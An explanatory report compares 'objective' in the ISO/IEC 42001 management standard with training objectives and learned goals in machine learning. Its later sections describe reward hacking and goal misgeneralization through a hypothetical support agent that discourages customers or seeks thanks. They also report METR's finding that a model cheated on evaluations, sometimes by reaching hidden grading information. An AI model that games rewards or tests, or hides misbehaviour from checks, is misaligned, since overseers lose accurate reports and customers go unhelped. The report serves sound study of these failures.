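# Organizational objectives and system objectives in ISO/IEC 42001 and in machine learning

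## What "objective" means in management standards and in machine learning

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing artificial intelligence (AI) within an organization. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. An organization such as a retailer, hospital or software company can adopt the standard and receive a certificate if it passes an outside audit. The certificate covers how the organization manages its AI work, not the quality of any individual AI system.

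ISO/IEC 42001 uses "objective" throughout to mean a result that an organization sets out to achieve. Machine-learning engineers use the same word for the quantity that a training procedure increases or decreases as it adjusts a model. A trained model may also end up pursuing something that nobody wrote down, and people often call that its objective too. Confusing these meanings can lead people to assume that an organization with well-documented "AI objectives" has checked what its AI pursues. No published study of the overlap seems to exist, so testing this assumption requires reading the standard clause by clause. Such a reading is interpretation, so this report gives clause numbers to let others check it.

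### What a management-system standard is

The ISO/IEC (2021) directives for standards writers define a management system as the set of connected elements an organization uses to establish policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. For a furniture maker that wants fewer broken chairs returned, these include its quality policy, its target for returns, the inspection at the end of the line, and the manager responsible for the target. A management-system standard lists what such a system must include but leaves the furniture maker to set the target.

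ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* divides management system standards into two types. Type A standards contain requirements, so an organization can claim to conform to them and have an outside auditor certify the claim. Type B standards offer only guidance, and organizations can't be certified against them. ISO/IEC 42001 is Type A, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security.

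The standards resemble one another because committees write them from the same text. Croft and Hortensius (2021), the chair and secretary of the ISO group that coordinates the standards, trace this text to a 2012 document called Annex SL, which now underlies nearly all of ISO's management-system standards. In the template, ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use*, the letters XXX mark each place where a committee inserts its own field, such as energy or road traffic safety. A committee may add its own text, but ISO/IEC require it to justify any change to a core definition.

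Subcommittee 42 of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). ISO/IEC JTC 1 resolved to create the subcommittee at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok, the management boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal in November 2017, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018. Voting on the final draft of the standard ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, and ISO/IEC published the 51-page text on 18 December. As of June 2026, ISO listed no revision of it.

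Other bodies have since adopted the text word for word. The Bureau of Indian Standards did so in July 2024, as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The European standards body CEN approved it on 13 March 2026, "without any modification" in the words of the European edition's endorsement notice. CEN's national members have until September 2026 to adopt that edition as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. A clause number therefore refers to the same requirement in all these editions.

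The template shaped ISO/IEC 42001's definition of "objective". Clause 3.6 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines an objective as a "result to be achieved", which could apply to any kind of organization. A note adds that AI objectives "are set by the organization", in line with its AI policy, to achieve specific results. The phrase "AI objective" is ambiguous in English, but the note reads like the template with "AI" in place of XXX. An AI objective is thus an objective about AI, as an energy objective is about energy, rather than an objective that the AI has.

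The drafters of ISO/IEC 42001 added a note to clause 3.11 to explain that "performance" covers both the results of using AI systems and the results of the management system, and that context will make clear which is meant. They added no similar note to clause 3.6 about the machine-learning sense of "objective".

### How ISO/IEC 42001 is built

How binding a passage in a standard is depends on its verb and where it appears. According to *Å skrive en standard* (2020), a set of training slides from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex labeled "normative" is part of the requirements, while one labeled "informative" is there to help the reader.

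The requirements proper are in clauses 4 to 10. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an overview by a data-protection officer, describes them as obligatory for any organization that seeks certification. They follow the order of the work:

- The organization determines its situation and considers what its AI systems are for (clause 4), and top management issues an AI policy (clause 5).
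- The organization plans. It assesses risks and decides how to treat them, defines a process for assessing effects on individuals and societies, and establishes its AI objectives under clause 6.2.
- It provides resources, competent staff and records (clause 7), then carries out what it planned (clause 8).
- It checks the result through monitoring, internal audits and a review by top management (clause 9), and corrects what fell short (clause 10).

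The subjects of the "shall" sentences in these clauses are the organization, its managers and staff, and things such as the AI policy, the impact assessment and the management review, but never an AI system.

Annex A is a table of 38 controls. A control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk, such as a required document, a test or an approval. The controls fall into ten groups, and each group opens with a control objective, a sentence stating the group's purpose. This is another use of the word "objective", but it causes no confusion. Control A.3.3, for instance, is a process for reporting concerns about the organization's role with respect to an AI system, and A.6.2.4 covers the verification and validation of a system.

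Annex A is labelled "normative", but an organization need not use all of its controls. Under clause 6.1.3, the organization determines which controls its risks call for, compares them with Annex A to check that no necessary control is missing, and adds its own controls where needed. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for what it included and left out. Readers therefore need this statement, as well as the certificate, to tell whether a certified organization uses a given control.

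Annex B gives guidance on each of the 38 controls. Its heading labels it normative, but the text almost always uses "should" (a "shall" at B.7.6 looks like a leftover from Annex A). Clause 6.1.3 requires an organization to consider the guidance for the controls it has determined, but under B.1 it does not have to justify which parts it follows. Most of what the standard contains about how a model learns, from the choice of learning algorithm to optimization methods, is in Annex B, so an organization can consider those passages, decide against them and still conform.

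Annex C, labelled "informative", is weaker still. It lists eleven objectives that an organization might adopt, including fairness, safety and privacy, and seven possible sources of risk. KAN (2015), the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, complained that users can "happily ignore" the recommendations in informative annexes and still comply with a standard. Annex D, also informative, covers using ISO/IEC 42001 in different sectors and alongside other management standards.

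### Four things that pass for a system's objective

Suppose a retailer deploys an AI agent to handle customer support. Each customer request becomes a ticket, which the agent answers and closes. The retailer wants its customers' problems solved, but that is hard to count, so it trains the agent with a reward of 1 for each ticket that stays closed for seven days and 0 for any other ticket. There are at least four answers to the question of what this agent's objective is.

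One is the organization's objective, in the sense of clause 3.6. It is the result the retailer wants, which is to have customers' problems solved. People decide on this objective and can write it down without knowing how the software works. It could stay the same if the retailer replaced the agent with a call centre.

The intended purpose is the use and context for which the retailer means the system, here answering support requests from its own customers about its own orders. Clause 4.1 requires an organization to consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. The intended purpose specifies a task, but not how well the system must perform it. An agent that answered every message badly would still be in use for its intended purpose, while one that the marketing department used to sell insurance would not be, even if it sold a lot.

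The training objective is the score that a machine learning procedure improves by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers. Developers run this automatic procedure instead of writing out a rule for every situation. The score is either a loss to minimize or a reward to maximize, and for this agent it is the 1 or 0 on each ticket. The introduction to the standard mentions the shift from "human-coded logic" to machine learning as one of the things that can make AI a special case for management.

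The retailer's reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the result the retailer wants, and the two can differ. The agent earns a 1 when a ticket stays closed because the problem was solved, but also when the customer gave up, started a new ticket instead of reopening the old one, or had a repaired kettle that didn't fail again until day nine. If a happy customer reopens the ticket to say thank you, the agent earns a 0 even though it solved the problem.

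The learned goal is an outcome that the trained agent consistently acts to bring about, whether or not anyone specified it. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent has wishes or awareness. The retailer can't look up the learned goal in a policy or in the training code. Someone has to infer it from what the agent does across many situations, especially unfamiliar ones. This agent's goal could be to solve customers' problems, to close tickets by any means, or to get customers to stop writing. These goals might be hard to tell apart when the agent is handling ordinary requests.

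The training objective and the learned goal can go wrong separately. The retailer might choose a poor reward and get an agent that is very good at discouraging people from writing back. Or it might choose a much better reward and still get an agent with a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. In either case, the organization's objective and the intended purpose would seem acceptable as written, and the retailer's own figures might look good too, with more tickets closed and fewer reopened.

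This retailer could at least notice this, since it both trains and uses the agent. A shop that bought a finished agent might never see the reward. Clause 4.1 requires an organization to determine its roles with respect to its AI systems, and a retailer with both roles has reason to look at the controls on both development and use.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains no test that the agent has to pass, because the ISO/IEC directives bar a management-system standard from including specifications, test methods or performance levels for an organization's products and services. Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and free of prescriptive requirements. But it can still require the retailer to define tests, keep records and investigate failures, and any of these might be enough to expose a bad reward or an unwanted goal.

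## How ISO/IEC 42001 has an organization set its AI objectives

The retailer has to decide what result it wants before it can write a useful test for its support agent. ISO/IEC 42001's rules for making that decision and following it up are mostly in clause 6.2. They depend on the definition of "objective" in clause 3.6 ("result to be achieved") and its four notes.

### The definition and its notes

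Note 1 allows an objective to be strategic, tactical or operational. The retailer's objectives could include losing fewer customers over five years, moving routine support to an AI agent by the autumn, and answering every message within a minute. Under Note 2, objectives can relate to different disciplines, such as finance or health and safety, and can cover the whole organization or a single project, product or process. So the retailer can set an objective for its support agent alone, though that objective would still belong to the retailer rather than to the agent.

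Under Note 3, an objective can also be expressed as an intended result, a purpose, an operational criterion or an AI objective, or with words such as "aim, goal, or target". An auditor can therefore accept a page headed "Support goals for next year" as a record of objectives. But machine-learning engineers use some of these words differently. A "target" is often the value that a model learns to predict, and an agent's "goal" is often whatever its behaviour tends to bring about. Engineers need to keep these ideas separate, so Note 3 would not work as a glossary of AI terms.

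Under Note 4, the organization sets AI objectives in line with its AI policy. Other passages in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition support the reading that these are the organization's own objectives. A note to clause 6.2 refers readers to Annex C for a list of "AI objectives", and the title of Annex C calls the same items "AI-related organizational objectives". One of them is AI expertise, meaning a supply of specialists who can assess, develop and deploy AI systems, which makes sense as an objective for a company but not for a support agent. Control A.2.3 uses the phrase "the organization's objectives with respect to AI systems", which is probably the clearest wording in the document.

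On this reading, a training objective becomes an AI objective only if people adopt it as one. If the support team's plan includes "average reward above 0.85 by June", that is a result the organization has set, so it fits the definition. The reward formula in the training code doesn't become an AI objective just because the software optimizes it. A learned goal that nobody chose can't be an AI objective, even if it is a good one.

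### A definition written for every field

The wording of clause 3.6 is older than ISO/IEC 42001 and comes from the harmonized structure, the shared template that ISO/IEC (2021) placed in Appendix 2 of Annex SL to their directives. The template has the same four notes, and the drafters added only "AI", once in Note 3 and three times in Note 4. The phrase "aim, goal, or target" was already in the template, so the drafters weren't making a judgment about the goals of AI systems by including it. The requirement in clause 4.1 that every organization determine whether climate change is a relevant issue also comes from the template.

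The template's wording can be misread when the field is AI, because people describe AI systems as having objectives. It causes no such confusion in the other fields that ISO gives as examples, such as food safety and quality, since nobody thinks of these as having objectives of their own.

The drafters could have marked the difference. ISO lets a committee add its own notes to a definition as long as they don't contradict the concept. A committee can also define its own kind of objective in a separate entry, as ISO 14001, the environmental standard, does for "environmental objective". ISO/IEC 42001 has no such entry for "AI objective" and relies on Note 4.

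ISO's advice to committees also gave the drafters no reason to examine the word "objective" more closely. ISO acknowledges that some fields have their own understanding of "risk", adopted over many years, but its advice on "objective" is "No additional guidance".

In a May 2026 circular, ISO (2026) announced a single edition of the directives that would apply from 5 October, with the drafting rules for management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 moved to Part 2. The new Part 1 covers the harmonized approach in Annex Q instead of Annex SL. ISO describes this as a reorganization that doesn't affect how committees develop these standards, so a revision of ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably start from the same definition.

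### From the AI policy to a written objective

Top management starts the planning cycle by establishing an AI policy under clause 5.2. The policy must suit the organization's purpose, provide a framework for setting AI objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and keep improving the management system. The retailer's policy might be that its AI systems should solve customers' problems without making it harder to reach a person. This policy sets no numerical target, but it rules out some objectives, such as halving calls to human staff by hiding the phone number.

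Clause 6.2 requires the organization to establish AI objectives "at relevant functions and levels", so the support department can have its own. Each objective must:

- be consistent with the AI policy
- be measurable, if that is practicable
- take into account applicable requirements, such as consumer law
- have someone monitoring it
- reach the people who need to know about it
- change when circumstances call for it
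- exist as documented information.

Annex C offers topics to start from, such as fairness or robustness, but no figures or dates, so the retailer would have to supply those. Its AI objective could read: "By 30 June, solve at least 85% of the problems that customers bring to the support agent, measured by tickets that stay closed for seven days."

The organization must also determine the answers to five planning questions. The retailer's might look like this:

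| Question in clause 6.2 | The retailer's answer |
|---|---|
| What will the organization do? | Retrain the agent on last year's tickets and pass refund disputes to a person |
| What resources will it need? | Two engineers for four months, a computing budget, and one day a week of a support supervisor's time |
| Who is responsible? | The head of customer support |
| When will the work be complete? | 30 June, with the final count on 7 July, when the last tickets have had their seven days |
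| How will the organization evaluate the results? | Each month, divide the tickets still closed after seven days by all the tickets the agent closed |

Strictly, only the objective has to be in writing. The organization must "determine" the answers to the five questions, and ISO advises committees that this verb doesn't specifically require documents as evidence of conformity. A retailer expecting an audit would probably write the answers down anyway.

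None of the five questions is about how the engineers trained the agent. The organization might mention the reward when it describes what it will do, for instance if the engineers planned to change it before retraining, but a plan can be complete without mentioning the reward.

Clause 6.2 does nothing to prevent another problem with the retailer's objective. Its measure, tickets that stay closed for seven days, is also the basis of the agent's reward. This is a natural choice because the retailer already collects the data, but it means that training pushes up the same number that the retailer will use to judge the agent.

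### Monitoring, review and correction

Clause 9.1 requires the organization to determine what it needs to monitor and measure, which methods to use, and when to measure and analyse the results. The organization must keep evidence of the results and evaluate the performance and effectiveness of the management system. Clause 9.1 and the clauses on management review and correction don't use the word "objective". They are connected to objectives through clause 6.2, which requires the organization to monitor its objectives, and clause 3.13, which defines effectiveness partly as the extent to which "planned results are achieved".

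Suppose the agent closes 10,000 tickets in June, and 8,700 of them are still closed seven days later. That is 87%, so the retailer has met its objective. But suppose 1,500 of those 8,700 customers had given up. Not counting any solved tickets that were reopened, the agent solved 7,200 problems, or 72%.

Whether clause 9.1 would reveal this depends on how one reads its requirement that the organization's methods ensure "valid results", as applicable. On a narrow reading, the retailer needs to count tickets correctly, with none missing and no errors in the database query. On a broader reading, it also needs to check that a closed ticket is a good sign that the problem was solved. It could phone 200 customers with closed tickets, of whom about 34 would report that they had given up.

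The standard doesn't define "valid", but the broader reading fits this objective better because the retailer wrote "solve at least 85% of the problems" and not just "keep 85% of tickets closed". The narrow reading would be much easier to defend if the objective had included only the proxy.

Under clause 9.3, top management reviews the system at planned intervals. The review's inputs include trends in monitoring results, audit results, and nonconformities and corrective actions. If the retailer monitors only closures, its directors will see 87% against a target of 85%. They must also consider changes in the needs and expectations of interested parties, so they could still notice that many customers are angry.

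Clause 10.2 applies when the organization has not fulfilled a requirement (a nonconformity). The organization must correct the problem and deal with its consequences. It must also assess whether to eliminate the cause, which involves identifying it and checking whether similar problems exist elsewhere. The organization then takes any action needed and reviews whether it worked.

Missing the 85% target doesn't seem to be a nonconformity in itself, because clause 6.2 requires an organization to set, monitor and update its objectives but not to reach them. A retailer that scored 79% could conform if it recorded the result and changed its plan, but a retailer that claimed 87% without evidence would not.

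A stricter reading is arguable, because clause 3.14 defines a requirement broadly enough to include a stated "need or expectation". Under ISO's advice to committees, requirements also include those that an organization adopts as an integral part of its management system, such as requirements for its products or processes. If the retailer had made 85% a condition for keeping the agent in service, missing it would probably be a nonconformity. Clause 8.1 adds a milder duty to consider corrective action when controls don't achieve their intended results.

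A training objective would most naturally come up during the search for causes. Someone investigating why customers give up might trace the problem to the reward, and then to what the agent had learned from it. But under clause 10.2 that search starts only when there is a nonconformity, and a score of 87% does not indicate one.

### Other uses of "objective", "goal", "target" and "alignment"

Clause 6.2 accounts for only a few of the places where "objective" appears, so the machine-learning sense could still be somewhere else in the document. A hand count of the Bureau of Indian Standards text, from the introduction to the end of Annex D and without the contents list, gives 114 uses of "objective" or "objectives":

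| Meaning | Uses | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational objective, without the label "AI objective" | 68 | Throughout, especially Annexes B, C and D |
| Control objective | 31 | Mostly Annexes A and B, including 20 headings that consist of the word "Objective" |
| AI objective | 12 | Five in clause 6.2, the rest in clauses 3.6, 5.1, 5.2, 6.1.2 and B.3.2 |
| Human-oversight objective | 2 | B.9.3 |
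| Audit objective | 1 | Clause 9.2.2 |
| Training objective | 0 | |

Human-oversight objectives concern how people supervise a system, for example by checking its outputs and overriding its decisions. Audit objectives are what an organization wants to find out from an internal audit. The organization sets both, as it does its AI objectives.

B.6.1.2 comes closest to the machine-learning sense of "objective". If an organization chooses fairness as an objective, the guidance recommends building it into several stages of development, including "model training". An engineer might do that by adding a penalty for unfair results to the loss, but fairness is still the organization's objective. The word "reward" doesn't appear in the standard, and "loss" appears only in clause 7.5.3, which covers protecting documents from loss of confidentiality or integrity.

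"Goal" or "goals" appears five times. One is in Note 3 to the definition, and another refers to an organization's environmental sustainability goals. The other three concern AI systems ("its goals" in B.6.2.2 and "design goals" twice in B.6.2.6), and their meaning depends on the surrounding controls.

The word "target" appears three times in the standard, not counting one "targeted". One use is in Note 3. Another is in B.6.2.4, where a "target minimum performance level" is a threshold that people set for a system. The third has the machine-learning meaning and is in B.7.6, which lists "labelling of the target variables" among common ways to prepare data. If the retailer trained a model to recognize unsolved problems from old tickets, the target variable would be the label "solved" or "unsolved" on each ticket, and the loss would measure how far the model's predictions were from those labels.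 So the standard mentions something that goes into a training objective, but as a step in preparing data.

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. In ISO/IEC 42001, "alignment" appears four times, and "aligned" and "aligns" three times each, never in this sense. Control A.2.3, "Alignment with other organizational policies", covers how an organization's objectives for AI fit with its policies in areas such as quality, security, safety and privacy. Elsewhere, these words describe agreement between standards, or between a risk assessment process and the AI policy.

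B.10.3 comes closer to the researchers' concern. It covers a supplier's system that doesn't perform as intended, or whose impacts are "not aligned with" the organization's responsible approach to AI. In either case, the organization should require the supplier to take corrective action. A buyer could use this passage to complain about an agent that drives customers away, but the complaint would be about the agent's effects, and the supplier could respond without establishing what the agent had learned to pursue.

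### Whether context makes the meaning clear

Clause 3.11 has a note on the two meanings of "performance". ISO's template has only two notes under that word, so the drafters wrote this third one themselves, which shows that they considered double meanings in at least one place. They wrote no similar note for "objective".

The standard has good reason to omit a note on the machine-learning meaning of "objective", since it never uses the word for a training objective. It does use "performance" in both senses: clause 9.1 concerns the performance of the management system, while B.6.2.6 covers error rates and other measures of an AI system's performance. Managers and auditors who have worked with ISO 9001 also know what a quality objective is, so they will expect an AI objective to have an owner, a date and a figure, and won't mistake it for a reward function.

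The defence seems right for those readers and for deciding whether an organization conforms to clause 6.2, but it is weaker for the engineers who build the system. Clause 6.2 requires the retailer to communicate its AI objectives, and an engineer may receive this one as a single line in an email: "AI objective for the support agent: 85% of tickets closed for seven days." The engineer could reasonably take that as an instruction about what to reward, especially as the line omits the part about solving problems.

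Context is also little help to people who never see the standard. A shop choosing between support agents might read in a brochure that the supplier "documents and monitors its AI objectives under ISO/IEC 42001". The claim could be true and still lead the shop to believe that someone had checked what the agent pursues. There seems to be no evidence on how often this happens. Suppliers could avoid the problem by borrowing the wording of control A.2.3 and writing "our company's objectives with respect to AI systems".

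## How a training objective shapes a system, and how a learned goal can differ from it

The retailer's AI objective is a sentence with a percentage and a date in it. To train an agent, the engineers instead have to supply a formula that a computer can evaluate for every ticket. This formula is usually an average loss or an expected reward.

### Average loss

Suppose the retailer trains the model mentioned earlier, which recognizes unsolved problems, on n old tickets that staff have labelled. The usual training objective is the average loss over those tickets:

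L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

- x₁ is the text of the first ticket, and y₁ is its label, 1 for solved or 0 for unsolved.
- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them.
- f(x₁; θ) is the model's prediction for the first ticket, a number between 0 and 1.
- ℓ is the loss on a single ticket, which measures how far the prediction is from the label.
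- L(θ) is the average of those losses.

If ℓ is the squared difference, and the model predicts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for three tickets labelled 1, 1 and 0, the losses are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, and their average is 0.07.

To bring the average down, the computer calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter rose a little. It then moves every parameter a small step the other way:

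new θ = θ − η × (gradient of L at θ)

Here η (eta) is the step size. For example, a toy model might have a single parameter, w, and predict w for every ticket. If w is 0.6 and the label is 1, the squared loss is 0.16 and the gradient is 2 × (0.6 − 1), or −0.8. With a step size of 0.1, w moves up to 0.68 and the loss falls to about 0.10. Real training repeats this update many thousands of times.

No one could tell from the number 0.68 alone that the engineers used a squared difference. If they had used the plain distance between prediction and label, the gradient would have been −1, and a step size of 0.08 would also have moved w from 0.6 to 0.68. The formula is in the training code, and the retailer can put the finished model into service by copying only the parameters. A large model might still represent internally how its trainers scored it, but the update rule doesn't guarantee this, so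 anyone who claims that a model "has" its training objective needs evidence about that particular model.

Language models are first trained with the objective of predicting the next word in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this objective only partially aligns with developers' goal of a product that gives people accurate and helpful information.

### Expected discounted reward

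The support agent has to act over several steps. It might ask a question, look up an order, suggest a repair and close the ticket, and nobody has a label for the right move at each point. Reinforcement learning gets around this by scoring what happens as a result of the agent's actions. In a simplified version of the notation that Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use, the quantity to maximize is:

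V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …]

- π (pi) is the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the support agent, the parameters θ determine the policy.
- s₀ is the situation at the start, a₀ is the agent's action, and s₁ is the situation that follows.
- R is the reward for that step.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
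- E means the expected value, an average over the situations the agent might start in and over chance, including chance in the agent's own choices.

For the support agent, R is 0 at every step except the last, when it is 1 if the ticket stayed closed for seven days. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at step 5 adds about 0.95 to the total and a reward at step 20 adds about 0.82. This mild discount favours short conversations, which the retailer may not have intended. The examples below ignore the discount, so the expected reward equals the share of tickets that earn a 1.

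Policy gradient methods, a common family of training methods, let the agent handle many tickets and then adjust its parameters. The adjustment makes an action more likely in similar situations if it led to more reward than average, and less likely if it led to less.

### A reward for talking customers out of it

Compare two policies that the agent could end up with, each handling 100 tickets:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
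|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 80 | 60 |
| Other customers talked out of reopening | 0 | 30 |
| Tickets still closed after seven days | 80 | 90 |
| Average reward | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Result reported against the 85% AI objective | Missed | Met |

Policy A is better for customers, but training favours policy B because it scores 0.90 and policy A scores 0.80. An agent could move from A to B by changing how it handles hard tickets. Suppose 60 of the 100 tickets are easy, and the agent solves them all under either policy. On the 40 hard tickets, attempting a repair works half the time, so it earns 0.50 on average. Telling the customer that nothing more can be done keeps the ticket closed three times out of four, so it earns 0.75.

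If the agent attempts a repair on 90% of hard tickets and discourages the customer on the other 10%, its average reward on them is 0.525. Discouragement earns more than that average and repair earns slightly less, so each round of updates makes discouragement a little more likely. The engineers never asked for this behavior, but training reinforces it because the agent occasionally tries it.

This is specification gaming, in which the agent scores well on the stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Because the objective here is a reward, people also call it reward hacking. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a common source of the problem: reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. The retailer wants closed tickets only as a means, but it rewards the agent as if they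 were the whole goal.

The AI objective uses the same proxy, so a manager comparing the two policies' monthly reports would see that A missed the target and B met it, and would probably keep B.

### Specification gaming in language models

Experiments have produced something close to policy B. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but no better at being correct. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback may also reward the appearance of correctness in agents built on language models, and that over a long task a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

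An organization can run into this problem without training a model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles in which the agent can observe one reward while a hidden score measures whether it behaved safely. Leading models with no training on these puzzles got high observed rewards but did worse on the hidden safety objectives, and further reinforcement learning didn't correct this. Grid puzzles are very different from customer support, but a retailer that bought a general-purpose model and wrote "keep tickets closed for seven days" in its instructions would be setting up a similar situation.

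Specification gaming also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on a set of software tasks. METR's main measure is the "50% time horizon", which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In some cases the model got at hidden information about how METR would check its answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup, and the result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

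| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from what is counted as doing the task. Someone who saw only the scores from the automatic checks would have no reason to ask what should count, like the manager with the monthly report on policy B.

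The METR result is limited evidence about training because METR observed the model during a test. Its figures don't show which training reward, if any, produced the cheating, and METR thinks that prompts and task wording also affect how often the model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

METR was also somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If future models showed much less cheating, METR could become more worried, because training might have taught them to avoid detection. The count of caught misbehaviour is therefore another proxy, and a developer who trained a model to lower it could repeat the retailer's mistake.

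Some methods can catch the problem earlier. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined parameter updates while training models on mathematical reasoning. The updates changed direction much more in runs where the model exploited a shortcut than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions taken from clean training delayed the exploitation and preserved more of the model's performance on the real task. This is useful, but it requires a clean reference and does not eliminate the exploitation.

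Developers can also reward individual reasoning steps instead of only the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds good evidence for this where each step is easy to check, mainly in mathematics, but finds that the evidence doesn't show whether such rewards would reveal an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) doubts that fixing exploits one at a time will work, because large models can reason about how people evaluate them. It treats reward hacking as a general problem rather than a set of separate bugs.

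### A goal that appears in no document

Suppose the retailer finds out about the discouraged customers and corrects the reward. The agent now earns a 1 only if an employee phones the customer a week later and confirms that the problem is gone. Policy A still scores 0.80 but policy B drops to 0.60, so training no longer favours discouraging customers. The training objective now very closely matches what the retailer wants.

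However, in 98% of the training tickets where the customer thanked the agent, the agent had solved the problem. An agent that learned to obtain thanks, and got them on every ticket, would earn an average reward of 0.98. An agent that solved every problem would earn 1.00, only 0.02 more.

Then the retailer starts selling smart thermostats. Customers thank the agent when the display lights up again, but many discover that night that the heating is still off. The agent is as good as ever at getting thanked, but it now solves the problem in only 65% of tickets and leaves the other 35% of customers without heating.

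This is goal misgeneralization. The agent learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, and it pursues that goal competently in new conditions. An auditor could read the AI policy, the AI objective and the reward code and still miss the learned goal, because none of them contains the word "thanks".

The retailer could distinguish this failure from specification gaming by checking the reward. Policy B scored well on the reward it was trained with, whereas the thanks-seeking agent scores badly on its reward once the thermostats arrive. The retailer would see the fall from 0.98 to 0.65 if it were still phoning customers. But phone calls cost money, so it may well have stopped making them when training ended.

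Even if the retailer saw the fall, it couldn't be sure of the cause, since an agent with no knowledge of thermostats would also do worse. A better test would use tickets where the right answer is unwelcome, such as "send it back and wait two weeks for a new one". If the agent gives that answer when an engineer asks what is wrong with the thermostat, but gives customers a cheerful temporary fix, it has the knowledge but is using it to pursue a different goal.

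Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can permit this kind of failure. In some training situations, a policy can do as well as possible on a proxy goal and still do badly on the true goal. Let α (alpha) be the share of such situations in training, and suppose training stops at some policy whose score is within ε (epsilon) of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, training could stop at a policy that is perfect at the proxy goal after deployment but does badly on the true one.

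In the retailer's case, α is 0.02. If the engineers would accept any agent within 0.02 of the best possible score, they would accept the one that seeks thanks. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce that agent instead of a better one.

The same paper proposes a remedy based on regret, the gap between the reward a policy gets and the reward the best policy would have gotten. Training repeatedly searches for the situations where the agent's regret is largest, instead of drawing from a fixed mix. For the support agent, that would mean many more tickets with unwelcome answers. In the paper's grid-world experiments, this approach led to goal misgeneralization less often than standard training, but didn't always prevent it. It also depends on being able to create the rare situations and reward the agent correctly in them, which is easier in a simulated maze than in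 customer support.

### Coins, gems and keys

The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralization used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and 0 for anything else, including reaching the end of the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

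When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents behaved much better, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in it. These results make the support agent's case look more hopeful than the theorem might suggest, since two unusual tickets in every hundred could be enough. But the difference between a solved problem and a grateful customer may be harder to see than a coin in the middle of a level.

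The agent might have learned to run to the end of the level or to the wall at the end, and either goal would have explained its behaviour. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The training method also has a second component, called a critic, which learns to estimate future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the agent passed through the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So even the component trained to predict reward had not learned that the reward was for reaching the coin. This is direct evidence that a trained system need not represent the formula used to train it.

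In another test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow things and seeking lines, so the agent's preference came from the way the network learns.

In a game with keys and chests, an agent learned to treat collecting keys, a means of opening chests, as an end in itself. It earned a reward only for opening chests, and chests were plentiful and keys scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

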